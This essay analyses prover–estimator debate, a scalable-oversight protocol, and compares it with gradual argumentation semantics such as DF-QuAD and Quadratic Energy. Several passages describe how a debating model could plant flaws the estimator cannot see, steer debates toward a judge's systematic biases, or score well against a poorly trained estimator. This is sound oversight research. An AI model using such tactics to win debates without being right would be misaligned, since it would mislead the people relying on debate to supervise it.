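The estimator grows as η shrinks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a circuit on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² is large enough, where n is the length of the question in bits and each gate may query the prover's strategy. The d² appears because the gains add up over the rounds, so δ has to be roughly η/(2d), and the number of corrections depends on 1/δ². The 2^(3q) appears because the number of corrections grows like 2^q, each correction adjusts 2^q probabilities, and the proof includes another factor of 2^q for writing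 out the whole distribution.

| Subclaims per round (q) | Combinations (2^q) | Factor in the estimator's size (2^(3q)) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 32,768 |
| 9 | 512 | about 134 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 10^18 |

This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant. A prover with a twenty-step proof can't present all twenty steps at once, but she can keep splitting it in half, which takes five layers with two subclaims each. She loses nothing by doing this, because an AND of two has a ρ of 2, which makes her initial reward 1/64, compared with 1/400 for a single AND of twenty.

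A majority is harder to break up. Suppose five of nine trials favour a drug, and the trials are split into three groups of three, containing three, one and one favourable trials. Two of the three groups then have a majority that doesn't favour the drug, so the prover would have to argue from partial counts instead of group majorities. This is awkward, because arguments from many independent pieces of evidence tolerate errors best.

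The upper bound on the estimator's size grows as 1/η². For the honest reward to stand out, η has to be a small fraction of 1/ρ^(d+1), so each extra layer multiplies the bound by about ρ². If every claim rested on a vote like that of the nine trials, each layer would multiply both the bound and the number of smallest claims by 9, so this guarantee would offer no saving over reading the whole tree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do claim a saving when ρ is much smaller than q, and they leave open whether a much smaller estimator could do the same job.

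Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change many minds about the problem. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which presented the earlier version of the protocol, she wrote that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, since anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Jacob Pfau had asked whether she was instead worried that the mere existence of a small estimator is too weak a result to matter in practice.

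Her point about soundness seems right. The bound is interesting only if an honest prover with a suitable argument is still guaranteed 1/ρ^(d+1).

### An average over questions

The bound applies to the prover's average payoff over questions drawn from some fixed distribution, and the tests also use averages. If a prover can win 0.5 on one question in a hundred and nothing on the others, her average gain is 0.005, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. The estimator could therefore be badly wrong about a rare kind of question and still satisfy the definition.

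Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this. They claim only that payoffs correlate with being right strongly enough to push training towards correct answers, not that the judge can tell who is right in each debate. They also suspected that no analysis could avoid averaging. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later presented a protocol that drops the probabilities and has a guarantee for each individual question.

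Average accuracy may be enough for training, since developers want a model that answers nearly all training questions correctly. It is less reassuring if the few questions the model gets wrong are those where errors do the most damage, or if the trained model later faces questions from a different distribution.

### The estimator replies to one particular prover

The proof fixes the prover first, then constructs an estimator for her by correcting the estimates against tests that use her strategy. So the theorem doesn't provide a single estimator that works against every prover. For example, an estimator matched to a prover who doesn't know where the flaw is would lose to a prover who knows which half contains it.

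Game theorists model this situation with a Stackelberg equilibrium. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and makes the best reply. The leader, here the prover, therefore picks the strategy that will do best once the follower has replied. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow both players to fall short of their best possible payoff by a small amount α, since training rarely finds an exact optimum.

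Their Theorem 6.2 assumes that two conditions each hold on nearly all questions: an honest prover can answer every subclaim in her decomposition, and the decomposition is ρ-stable. Then in every one of these equilibria, the prover answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly. The 5ε consists of 2ε for questions on which either condition fails, ε from η, and 2ε from the players' imperfect strategies.

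Here, "nearly all" means that each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. With ε = 0.01, ρ = 3 and six layers (d = 6), the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers if each condition fails on no more than about one question in 219,000. Failures must be this rare because an honest prover can lose nearly 1 in a single debate that goes wrong, while she gains 1/2,187 in an ordinary one.

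The leader–follower structure suggests updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover learns from debates against an estimator that has already adapted to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that developers can check whether training has worked from the prover's average payoff, which will fall below a known threshold if it hasn't. However, this check is reliable only if the estimator is well trained. In the nine-trial debate, the prover earned 0.289 instead of 0.111 because the estimator played badly, and a dishonest prover facing a poorly trained estimator could also score above the threshold.

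Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, call this kind of guarantee much weaker than one in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The estimator's winning strategy can depend on the prover's in complicated ways, and they say training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium is less stable and less tractable in practice.

### Knowing what the prover knows

A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the prover and estimator have access to the same heuristics. In the formal model, the estimator can call the functions that make up the prover's strategy. In practice, the two would be copies of one model or closely related models. When Gurkenglas said he couldn't find this assumption stated anywhere, Irving conceded that the authors had failed to spell it out because they had worked with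 it for so long.

If the estimator can see the prover's thoughts or context, and the two models are similar, Irving expects the prover to be unable to hide things from the estimator. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, this argument fails, and the prover may be able to make arguments that it can navigate but the estimator can't defend against. Irving summarized this by saying that some rule of the form "B knows what A knows" has to hold, where A is the prover and B is the estimator.

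In the primality example, if the prover has only the large number x, neither debater can say which interval contains a factor, so the estimator can safely give each of the ten intervals a 0.9 chance of containing none. If the prover had instead made x by multiplying two primes of her choice, she would know the interval. She could then say the estimator's 0.9 for that interval was too high and receive 0.9 from the judge. An estimator with access to the same computation could get the primes from it instead of having to factor x.

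So the guarantee covers flaws that are hidden from both debaters. It extends to a flaw the prover planted only if the estimator can access whatever she knows about it. Using two copies of a model doesn't ensure this if one has private reasoning that the other never sees.

### A judge with a consistent bias

Charlie Steiner raised a different problem in the same discussion. The formal model treats the judge's answers as the truth, but people may tend to rate negative-sounding claims as improbable and positive-sounding ones as probable. The prover could exploit this bias because she writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue. Steiner considered having the estimator predict the judge's answers instead of the truth, but thought this would fail too, because the judge's answers need not be consistent with each other.

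Suppose the current claim is "at least 90% of patients survive", and the estimator has given it a probability of 1. The prover calls that too high and offers one subclaim, "no more than 10% of patients die". It means the same thing, but this judge would reject it. If the estimator also gives the subclaim 1, he is consistent, but the prover wins when the judge rejects it. If he gives it 0 to match the judge, he contradicts his earlier 1, and she wins the consistency check. Giving the first claim 0 wouldn't have helped, because she could have called that too low and offered a positive rewording that the judge would accept. A probability of 0.5 would be off by 0.5 in either case.

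Irving's reply separated two questions. The first is whether it would be safe, even with small disturbances, to drop the debate and follow every branch of the tree to the end, with people answering every smallest question. The second is whether training by debate, which is meant to get the result of that enormous computation without doing all of it, leads to something like that result. He called systematic bias a big issue and wrote that it can already make the full computation unsafe, before the second question comes up.

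This concedes the objection for prover–estimator debate, though other schemes that rely on human answers have the problem too. Debate can also make the problem worse. A bias that affects only some questions might not change the outcome in the full tree, but a prover who chooses the path can lead every debate to those questions.

Irving proposes a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). The prover's opponent may replace the judge's answers with its own on some questions, as long as those questions make up at most a small fraction ε of some reference distribution. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover can then win only with an argument that survives errors on that fraction of questions. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

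The choice of reference distribution is also a problem. If it reflects the questions people ordinarily get, trained debaters may steer towards strange ones that it barely covers, and the judge could be wrong about most of those while being right about nearly everything else. A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when there is often no correct answer to compare with. Two suggestions in reply were to pay teams of experts for better answers, and to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. The second sets ε by what still allows useful progress rather than by what is safe. None of this would help much with Steiner's judge, whose bias affects far more than a small fraction of questions.

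### Training models in the two roles

Apparently only one published experiment has trained language models as prover and estimator. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark with passages several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, played the two roles. Larger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) stood in for the judge, settling the smallest claims by majority vote over several checks.

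Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator learned in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, in line with the recommendation to let the follower adapt. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the judge's verdict, rather than on the protocol's payoff. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, with rewards for finding badly estimated subclaims and for reaching correct final answers, so the game was no longer zero-sum.

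Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed close to 0.6 with no upward trend, and its Brier score was noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its divergence from the original model, which measures how much training changed its behaviour, stayed almost flat. Brier scores also fluctuated in the versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, where prover rewards were near zero. The 8-billion run took four days for 120 iterations.

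A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter version suggests why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 0.5 at every level even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that models can't readily learn the theory's incentives through gradient-based training. They call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale. That is hard to accept because the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and no training signal for the quality of subclaims. They also write in their abstract that agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, but the prover barely changed, so it can't have learned much exploitation.

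They acknowledge that the results don't refute the protocol. They didn't construct any arguments with hidden flaws, so the experiment couldn't test whether an estimator can cope with them. It does show that small models have trouble with the basic skills the theory takes for granted, such as splitting a claim into relevant parts and assigning each a sensible probability.

Guan and Hou suggest a better test would start with claims that a program can check, to make the rewards less noisy, and train the estimator to a good standard before the prover starts learning. They would add deep trees and hidden flaws only once both roles work. In the 2025 discussion, Irving had similarly complained that most experiments on supervising strong models since the original human debates have been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate, and wanted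 success to mean that they reach the right answer with very high reliability, rather than that they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

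## How gradual semantics compute the strength of a claim

In gradual argumentation, people or models choose only the base scores. A formula then computes every final strength, including that of the main claim, so no estimator is needed.

### The framework and its two steps

Formally, a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework consists of four things:

- a finite set A of arguments
- a set R⁻ of attacks, each an ordered pair (b, a) meaning that b attacks a
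- a set R⁺ of supports, which are also ordered pairs, with no pair in both sets
- a function τ that gives each argument a base score, usually between 0 and 1

A gradual semantics gives each argument a final strength σ, usually on the same scale. Rewording an argument doesn't change any strength unless somebody also changes a score or a link.

Most of these functions share a form that Mossakowski and Neuhaus identified and that Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, developed further. To find the strength of an argument a:

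1. An aggregation function combines the final strengths of a's attackers and supporters into one number, α. It is positive if the supporters outweigh the attackers and negative if the attackers outweigh the supporters.
2. An influence function takes the base score τ and moves it up or down according to α.

An argument with no attackers or supporters has an α of 0, which leaves its base score unchanged. The strengths of all other arguments depend on the scores of these arguments.

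The first step uses final strengths rather than base scores, which means that the attackers and supporters of an argument need their own strengths first. If the graph has no cycles, one pass from the edge to the main claim is enough, and the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. (In a graph with cycles, the calculation has to repeat until the numbers settle, and sometimes they never do.)

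### Three formulas

Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, designed DF-QuAD for maps of the issues and options in hard decisions. It first computes a total for each side:

support total = 1 − Π(1 − strength of each supporter)

attack total = 1 − Π(1 − strength of each attacker)

Here Π means that the terms are multiplied together. Each new supporter closes part of the remaining distance to 1, so two supporters at 0.5 make a total of 0.75 and three make 0.875. An empty side has a total of 0. The aggregate α is the support total minus the attack total, and it moves the base score that fraction of the way towards 1 or 0:

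σ = τ + (1 − τ) × α if α is positive

σ = τ + τ × α if α is negative or 0

In the nine-trial case, the claim has a base score of 0.5. Six trials support it and three attack it, each with a strength of 0.9. The support total is 1 − 0.1⁶ = 0.999999 and the attack total is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. The difference is 0.000999, so the claim's strength rises only to about 0.5005, even though twice as many trials favour the drug as don't.

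Potyka's Quadratic Energy semantics, also from 2018, adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' strengths to get α. It then passes α through a curve that stays below 1:

h = α² / (1 + α²)

σ = τ + (1 − τ) × h if α is positive

σ = τ − τ × h if α is negative or 0

For the nine trials, α is 5.4 − 2.7 = 2.7 and h is 7.29/8.29, or about 0.879. The claim ends at 0.940.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim proposed the Euler-based semantics in *Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2018), after setting out principles that they thought any such method should satisfy and checking existing methods against them. It uses the same α as Quadratic Energy but a different second step:

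σ = 1 − (1 − τ²) / (1 + τ × e^α)

If α is 0, then e^α is 1 and the formula returns τ. For the nine trials, α is 2.7, so e^α is about 14.9, the fraction is 0.75/8.44, and the claim's final strength is 0.911.

### Why DF-QuAD hardly moves

All three formulas limit how much a set of arguments can change a claim's strength, but they apply the limit at different points. Quadratic Energy and the Euler-based semantics subtract the total strength of the attackers from that of the supporters, then compress the difference. DF-QuAD compresses each side before subtracting. Three trials at 0.9 combine to 0.999 and six combine to 0.999999, so the result barely reflects which side had more trials.

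Adding favourable trials can't fix this. The support total can't exceed 1, and the attack total is already 0.999, so the claim can't rise above 0.5005 however many more favourable trials there are. The same formulas give the following strengths for some variations on the case:

| Trials for and against, with the strength of each | DF-QuAD | Quadratic Energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for, none against, 0.9 | 0.950 | 0.724 | 0.664 |
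| 6 for, 3 against, 0.9 | 0.5005 | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| 3 for, 6 against, 0.9 | 0.4995 | 0.060 | 0.274 |
| 6 for, 3 against, 0.3 | 0.613 | 0.724 | 0.664 |
| 60 for, 57 against, 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.940 | 0.911 |

Under DF-QuAD, a single good supporting trial raises the claim's strength far more than six good trials for it and three against. Weakening the trials in the six-to-three case can also raise the claim's strength. If a reader gives each trial a strength of only 0.3, neither side is saturated and the claim reaches 0.613. With equally strong trials and a neutral base score, the claim can reach at most 0.625, which happens when each trial has a strength of about 0.2.

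This behaviour is reasonable for some kinds of argument. If each supporter is a complete reason to accept the claim, one sound reason is enough and a sixth adds little. If both sides seem to have a conclusive reason, the arguments haven't settled anything, so returning to the base score is fair. But the nine trials are pieces of evidence whose number matters, so DF-QuAD is a poor choice for combining them.

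Quadratic Energy does count them. Because it squares α, it also reduces the effect of small advantages and increases the effect of large ones. A net support of 0.2 moves a claim 4% of the way to 1, while a net support of 2 moves it 80% of the way.

The Euler-based semantics treats support and attack differently, as the second and third rows show. Six supporting trials and three attacking ones raise a neutral claim by 0.411, but three supporting and six attacking lower it by only 0.226. No amount of attack can bring an argument below the square of its base score, which is 0.25 for a neutral claim and 0.81 for an argument that starts at 0.9. An argument that starts at 1 stays there whatever attacks it. This formula therefore suits cases where the base scores are reliable and the links are less certain.

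These differences matter inside the graph as well as at the main claim. Take the earlier example of a single drug trial whose patients knew which treatment they were getting, with base scores of 0.9 for the trial, 0.6 for the objection and 0.5 for the claim:

| | Trial after the objection | Claim without the objection | Claim with the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.360 | 0.950 | 0.680 |
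| Quadratic Energy | 0.662 | 0.724 | 0.652 |
| Euler-based | 0.873 | 0.664 | 0.659 |

The formulas give the claim similar final strengths, but they differ in how much the objection affects it. Under DF-QuAD, the objection greatly weakens the trial and lowers the claim's strength by 0.27. Under the Euler-based semantics, the objection has little effect, and strengthening it would barely change the result.

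### The 2026 repair

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, collected cases in which the established formulas give results they consider unreasonable, and built new ones to avoid them. They start from how much the formulas disagree. In one small graph about AI and jobs, a neutral claim has one attacker at 0.9 and two weak supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.19, Quadratic Energy 0.37 and the Euler-based semantics 0.41. (They also report 0.62 for a fourth formula, modelled on neural networks, which would put it on the opposite side of a half. The definition they give for that formula actually works out to 0.35, so the disagreement here is about degree.)

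Some criticisms of DF-QuAD concern scores of exactly 0 or 1. A single attacker with a strength of 1 reduces a claim with no supporters to 0, whatever its base score. Adding one supporter with a strength of 1 returns the claim to its base score, even if a second attacker with a strength of 1 is added too.

Their complaint about Quadratic Energy is the last row of the first table. The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums, so sixty trials against fifty-seven count exactly as much as six against three. To Alfano and colleagues, an argument over which the evidence is almost evenly split should stay close to its base score. They therefore shrink the difference when both sides are large:

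δ = α × |α| / (sum of supporters' strengths + sum of attackers' strengths)

Their double-rectified-linear semantics then adds δ to the base score and cuts off the result at the ends of the scale. To put both on the same footing, it stretches the base score from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, does the addition, and shrinks the total back:

σ = (clamp(2τ − 1 + γ × δ) + 1) / 2

The clamp function replaces anything below −1 with −1 and anything above 1 with 1, hence the name. The constant γ sets how much the arguments count relative to the base score. With γ at 1, the nine trials have a δ of 7.29/8.1 = 0.9, and the claim's final strength is 0.95. With sixty trials against fifty-seven, δ drops to 0.07 and the final strength is 0.535.

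Alfano and colleagues tested this on 600 random graphs in which attacks outweighed supports by about 2, with up to 1,000 supporters on one claim. As the graphs grew, Quadratic Energy and the Euler-based semantics kept changing the claim's strength by the same amount, while the new formulas and DF-QuAD changed it less and less.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the arguments. Suppose 117 independent and equally reliable witnesses report on a single yes-or-no fact, and 60 say yes. By the ordinary rules of probability, the 57 no reports cancel 57 of the yes reports, so the conclusion is as strong as if only three witnesses had reported, all saying yes. In that case, using only the difference, as Quadratic Energy does, is correct. The new formula fits better if such an even split suggests that the witnesses are less reliable than they seemed.

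Alfano and colleagues also offer a version that divides by the larger of the two sums instead of their total. For the nine trials, this gives a δ of 1.35, which the clamp cuts to 1, so the claim's final strength is 1 despite three good trials against it.

The twenty-step proof needs arguments that count only when they hold together, and none of these formulas allows that. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) adds this by letting a set of assumptions jointly attack or support another assumption. In its example, a forecast of bad weather and the absence of friends jointly count against having a picnic. If both have high scores, the picnic should end up weak, but if they have scores of 0.1 and 0.2, it should stay strong. The paper's semantics adds a function that combines the scores within a set before the usual two steps. The twenty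 steps could then support the conclusion as one set.

### Language models as the source of arguments

For a long time somebody had to write the arguments and draw the links by hand, or extract them from sources such as social media. Language models can now do both and supply the base scores too. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use them to decide whether a claim is true:

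1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. This gives a tree of depth 1. For depth 2, the model also writes an argument for and an argument against each of those, which makes seven nodes with the claim.
2. The model gives each argument a confidence between 0% and 100%, which becomes its base score. The claim gets either a neutral 0.5 or a confidence of its own.
3. DF-QuAD computes the strength of the claim. If it is above 0.5, the verdict is "true".

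In one example, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model gives 0.85 to the argument that they were controversial and 0.70 to the objection that there are no precise historical records. The claim's final strength is 0.75, so it is correctly classified as "true". From a neutral start, those two scores would give only 0.575, so the model must have already given the claim itself about 0.7.

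According to the instructions, each confidence should reflect both how well an argument supports or refutes the statement above it and whether the argument is accurate, so a true but irrelevant argument should get a low score. In a debate, by contrast, the estimator judges only whether a subclaim is true.

Freedman and colleagues see an advantage in argumentation over methods that break a problem into parts. The claim "It is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough" has no obvious subclaims that would jointly settle it, but arguments for and against it are easy to find. A prover in a debate would have to turn those arguments into subclaims with an agreed aggregator before the game could start.

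They tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, based on common misconceptions, questions that take several steps of reasoning, and medical exams. They also tested the larger GPT-4o on the medical claims. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones now outperform them. Accuracy was mostly close to what the same model achieved when asked directly or told to reason step by step. With a depth-1 tree and a score for the claim, GPT-4o mini got 81% on the misconceptions, compared with 79% for the best of the simpler methods. It did worse than the best simpler method on the multi-step questions (74% compared with 77%) and the medical claims (71% compared with 74%). GPT-4o got 83% on the medical claims with the same kind of tree and 85% without one.

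Much of the accuracy came from the claim's own score. When Freedman and colleagues fixed that score at 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell to 74%, 66% and 62% with depth-1 trees, and GPT-4o's fell to 74% on the medical claims. The trees' reliable contribution is a record of how the verdict came about. A user can change a score or add an argument, and the formula will recompute the answer.

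These experiments don't help much in choosing between formulas, because with one argument on each side and a neutral claim, DF-QuAD, Quadratic Energy and the Euler-based semantics all return "true" exactly when the supporting argument has the higher score. Freedman and colleagues ran Quadratic Energy as a check, and on trees of this kind its accuracy matched DF-QuAD's for every model and every set. The formulas differ in the nine-trial case because of saturation, which requires several strong arguments on each side.

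*MArgE*, a later system, can produce graphs of that size. Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MArgE*, have three small open models (with 4 to 8 billion parameters) each write up to three arguments about a claim, for or against, and optionally up to three more about each of those. They join the resulting trees at the claim, merging similar arguments if they wish. GPT-4o mini, which wrote none of the arguments, then rates each one, and DF-QuAD computes the verdict as before. Ng and colleagues used the same three kinds of claim:

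| Accuracy | Misconceptions | Several-step reasoning | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| *MArgE*, claim fixed at 0.5 (depth 1) | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| *MArgE*, claim rated by GPT-4o mini (depth 2) | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Letting GPT-4o mini rate the claim as well as the arguments added about 13 percentage points on average, far more than any other design choice. The setup in the last row scores higher than GPT-4o mini alone on two sets, so the arguments from weaker models seem to help a little, though not on medical questions.

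DF-QuAD may be partly responsible for how little the arguments contribute. If GPT-4o mini rates a claim at 0.75, the verdict changes to "false" only if the attack total exceeds the support total by more than 0.33. Two arguments rated 0.7 on each side bring both totals to at least 0.91, and since totals can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 0.09. When both sides have several decent arguments, the claim's own rating therefore decides the verdict.

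Ng and colleagues also compared *MArgE* with an ordinary debate between two of the small models. One model argued for the correct verdict and the other against it for three rounds, and then GPT-4o mini judged the debate. Accuracy depended heavily on which model had which role. With Llama and Phi on the misconceptions, it was 82% or 84% when Llama argued for the correct verdict, and 68% or 59% when Phi did. *MArgE* reached about 82% with the same pair. Across all pairs and sets, its depth-2 version beat the best arrangement of debaters by up to 8.4 points and lost to it by at most 2.6.

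Structured debate was meant to stop judges from simply siding with the better debater. A fixed formula avoids this problem because no judge decides the outcome at the end. But the formula still needs scores for the arguments, and here a single model assigned them with no one to challenge it. The debates in this comparison were also free-form exchanges between untrained debaters, with no subclaims or probabilities, so they don't show how well prover–estimator debate would do.

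Other systems start from arguments that people have already made. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026), a model reads the text of a political debate and extracts the arguments, the links between them and a starting strength for each argument. The system refines those strengths using the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, then applies Quadratic Energy. In the paper's example, the argument that a carbon tax reduces emissions starts at 0.7. An argument about costs to households, with a strength of 0.6, attacks it, and an argument about investing the revenue in renewable energy, with a strength of 0.8, supports it. The carbon tax argument's final strength is 0.712.

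## What each method passes from subclaims to the main claim

In gradual argumentation, a formula calculates an argument's score from the scores beneath it, which is how the carbon tax argument got 0.712. In a debate, the estimator first forecasts a probability for the main claim, and the distribution he later gives for the subclaims has to support that forecast.

With six layers and two subclaims per claim, a full tree has 126 subclaims. One debate assigns probabilities to only 12 of them, and the judge settles one of those 12. Only the pursued subclaim's marginal probability carries over from each distribution to the next round.

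In gradual semantics, every branch enters the calculation, but each argument passes only its final strength to the argument it supports or attacks. The graph and the base scores determine the result, as *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) points out for DF-QuAD. So if two arguments rest on the same unreliable source and the graph has no node for that source, they pass on the same strengths as two unrelated arguments would.

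Neither literature seems to cover what this means for the nine trials and the twenty steps, but the answer follows from ordinary probability and the published rules.

### Nine trials, one set of marginals

In the nine-trial case, each reading has a 0.1 chance of being wrong, and the main claim holds if at least five trials truly favour the drug. If the errors are independent, all six favourable readings are right with probability 0.531 and exactly five are right with probability 0.354, and the claim holds in both cases. It also holds if two of the six are wrong but at least one unfavourable reading is wrong too, which adds 0.027. Including the rarer combinations, the main claim is true with probability of about 0.913.

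Now suppose that in 30% of cases two of the six favourable readings are wrong together, with every pair equally likely. Each favourable reading is in the wrong pair in a third of those cases, so its chance of error is still 0.1. Suppose also that the three unfavourable readings are wrong only in the other 70% of cases, where the favourable readings already form a majority. The claim then fails exactly when a pair is wrong, so its probability is 0.70.

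| How the errors occur | Probability that most trials favour the drug |
|---|---|
| Never more than one among the six favourable readings | 1 |
| Independently | 0.913 |
| In all nine readings at once, from a single cause | 0.90 |
| In pairs among the six | 0.70 |

Every row has the same marginals. No joint distribution with these marginals gives a value below 0.70, because the six readings contain 0.6 errors on average and each failure requires at least two errors.

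An estimator can give 0.70 or 0.913, with a distribution to match. A gradual semantics receives nine strengths of 0.9 in all four cases, so it has to return the same answer each time. The Euler-based answer, 0.911, is very close to the probability under independence, but only by coincidence. If each reading were right half the time, the probability would be 0.5 and the Euler-based strength 0.769. If each were right 99% of the time, they would be 0.999 and 0.930.

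The joint distribution therefore contains information that the strengths lack, but the debate doesn't directly check whether that information is right. Suppose that over many such questions the errors are independent, and that the prover knows nothing about any trial beyond its marginal probability. The estimator can still give the main claim a probability of 0.70 and support it with a joint distribution in which errors come in pairs. The prover gains nothing on average in round 1, because his two statements agree, or in round 0, because his marginals are right. But a prover who answers "true" in the opening now wins 70% of the time instead of 91.3%, and her average payoff drops from 0.101 to 0.078.

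So the payoffs favour an estimator who assumes the worst dependence that the marginals allow. To go below 0.70, he would have to understate the probability of some trial, and the prover could profit by sending that trial to the judge. To expose a false assumption about dependence, she would have to add a subclaim about several readings together, such as "at most one of the six favourable readings is wrong", which takes more work to check than a single trial. This is consistent with the completeness guarantee, which applies to provers who can answer every subclaim correctly. Even so, the estimator's joint distribution may not be his honest opinion about how the errors are related.

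### Twenty steps and two ways to draw them

When each step of the twenty-step proof has probability 0.95, the conclusion has probability 0 if the estimator knows that exactly one step is false, 0.358 if the steps are independent, and 0.95 if the steps can only fail all together, through one shared misunderstanding. This range is wider than the one for the trials.

The result of a gradual semantics depends on how someone represents the proof. Each step can support the conclusion with a strength of 0.95, with the conclusion starting at a neutral 0.5. Alternatively, the conclusion can start at 1, and each step's possible failure can attack it with a strength of 0.05.

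| | DF-QuAD | Quadratic Energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps as supporters | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Possible failures as attackers | 0.358 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

The first drawing shows twenty steps that all have to hold as twenty separate reasons, any of which would help, so a longer proof looks stronger. Prakken explains in *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability* that this is wrong because a step of a proof is part of the argument, and counting the parts measures only how complex the inference is. More steps may even weaken the argument, since they give an opponent more places to attack.

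With the second drawing, DF-QuAD multiplies twenty factors of 0.95, which gives exactly the probability for independent steps. The other two formulas give different values. The drawing is useless under the Euler-based semantics because that semantics never weakens an argument that starts at 1.

Even the good drawing can't give the conclusion a strength of 0 when both debaters know that exactly one step is wrong, because the attackers have strengths of 0.05 whether or not anyone knows this. A modeller could fix that by adding the attacker "this proof contains a mistake" with a strength of 1. DF-QuAD then correctly takes the conclusion to 0, but the modeller has to work out the effect of the dependence first and enter it by hand.

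*Gradual Semantics for Weighted Bipolar SETAFs* (Yun and Vesic, 2021) adapts three well-known gradual semantics to graphs in which a set of arguments can attack jointly, and the assumption-based version by Rapberger and colleagues also allows joint support. Joint support can represent the steps of the proof as a set, but someone still has to choose how to combine their scores. Multiplying them gives 0.358, which is correct if the steps are independent, and taking the lowest gives 0.95, which is correct if the steps are either all true or all false. Choosing a rule therefore also makes an unstated assumption about how the steps depend on each other.

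### When one sound reason is enough

DF-QuAD is easiest to defend when a single true support would establish the claim. Its support total, 1 − Π(1 − strength), is the probability that at least one support is true, if the supports are independent and their strengths are read as probabilities. For a claim with a base score of 0 and no attackers, this total is also the final strength.

Suppose a claim has q supports and each fails with probability ε. Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of ε^q that all the supports fail, but if their errors have a common cause, the chance can be as high as ε. For example, suppose six people copy a figure from the same table, which has a 0.1 chance of being wrong. Multiplying puts the chance that all six are wrong at one in a million instead of one in ten, so the claim gets a strength of 0.999999 when it should get 0.9.

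With arguments on both sides, DF-QuAD still has a probability reading if the base score is 0.5. Let S be the chance that at least one supporter is sound and A the chance that at least one attacker is. Say that the claim is true if only the supporting side has a sound reason, false if only the attacking side does, and settled by a coin toss otherwise. For independent sides, its probability is

S(1 − A) + ½ × [SA + (1 − S)(1 − A)] = ½ + ½ × (S − A)

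which is DF-QuAD's formula for a neutral claim. (With any other base score the match generally fails once both sides have arguments.) In the nine-trial case each side almost certainly has at least one sound reading, so nearly everything rests on the coin toss, and the strength of 0.5005 makes sense. It answers a different question from the debate's. The debate's aggregator counts the trials, and no assumption about dependence would turn one rule into the other.

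### Argumentation that does keep a distribution

Some work in formal argumentation does represent dependence, but it is slower to compute. Alfano and colleagues contrast gradual semantics with probabilistic argumentation, which considers every graph that could result from including or leaving out each uncertain argument. It gives each graph a probability, then adds up the probabilities of the graphs in which a given argument is acceptable. Gradual strengths usually take polynomial time to compute, but the probabilistic calculation can be as hard as the hardest counting problems, because twenty uncertain arguments already give over a million graphs, as many as the entries in a joint distribution for twenty subclaims.

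*Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* (2018) describes another branch, which puts a probability distribution over the arguments. One of its rules is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Separate strengths for A and B aren't enough to calculate P(A and B).

Many probabilistic models assume independence anyway. *Formulating Semantics of Probabilistic Argumentation by Characterizing Subgraphs* (2016) does so, while acknowledging that the assumption isn't always appropriate and that dropping it lets dependence be represented properly. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) proves that if all arguments are independent, learning that one holds doesn't change the probability of any other. Conditional probabilities then add no information, even though learning that an attacker holds should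 make the argument it attacks less likely.

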